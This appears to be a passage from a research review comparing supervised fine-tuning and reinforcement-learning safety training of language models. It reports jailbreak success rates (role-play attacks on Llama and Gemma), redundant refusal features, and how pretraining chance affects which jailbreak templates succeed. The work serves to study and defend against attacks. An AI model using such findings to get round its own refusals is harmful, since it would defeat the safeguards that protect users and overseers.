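A difference inside the model matters for comparing SFT with RL only if it helps predict which attacks will succeed. Some internal tests miss even large differences in behavior. Binchi Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using Llama 3's activations. It was about 99.7% accurate on the base model, the model trained on fixed refusals and the model trained on natural replies, even though these models differed greatly in safety. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have picked up on style instead of harm. Kim and colleagues, however, reported that TARS made models better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart internally.

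Nguyen and colleagues suggest that role-play and similar attacks work well on SFT models because attention heads are sensitive to wording. This explanation fits the Llama results, where role-play succeeded 65% of the time after SFT and almost never after ORPO. But it doesn't account for the results on Gemma. Both methods spread refusal over many parts of that model, yet a mixed set of direct requests and attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after SFT and never after ORPO.

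Removal tests can also mislead by making a backup part look unimportant. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found redundant refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones.

Another problem is that chance in pretraining affects which jailbreaks work on a model. Chang and colleagues gave 75 small base models the same safety training, SFT followed by DPO, twice each, changing only the order of the examples. They compared how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. These failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same base model, 0.811 between base models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between base models pretrained on different data. The attack template that worked best on one model still worked best after reordering the safety examples in 67% of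 pairs, but after a new pretraining run in only 27%.

The matched comparisons train SFT and RL copies from the same base model, which removes variation between base models. But an internal weakness found in one base model may not predict which jailbreaks work on another, even if developers train both in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues had only one pretraining run per model family, so the link they found between attention heads and role-play could be peculiar to the Llama model they used.
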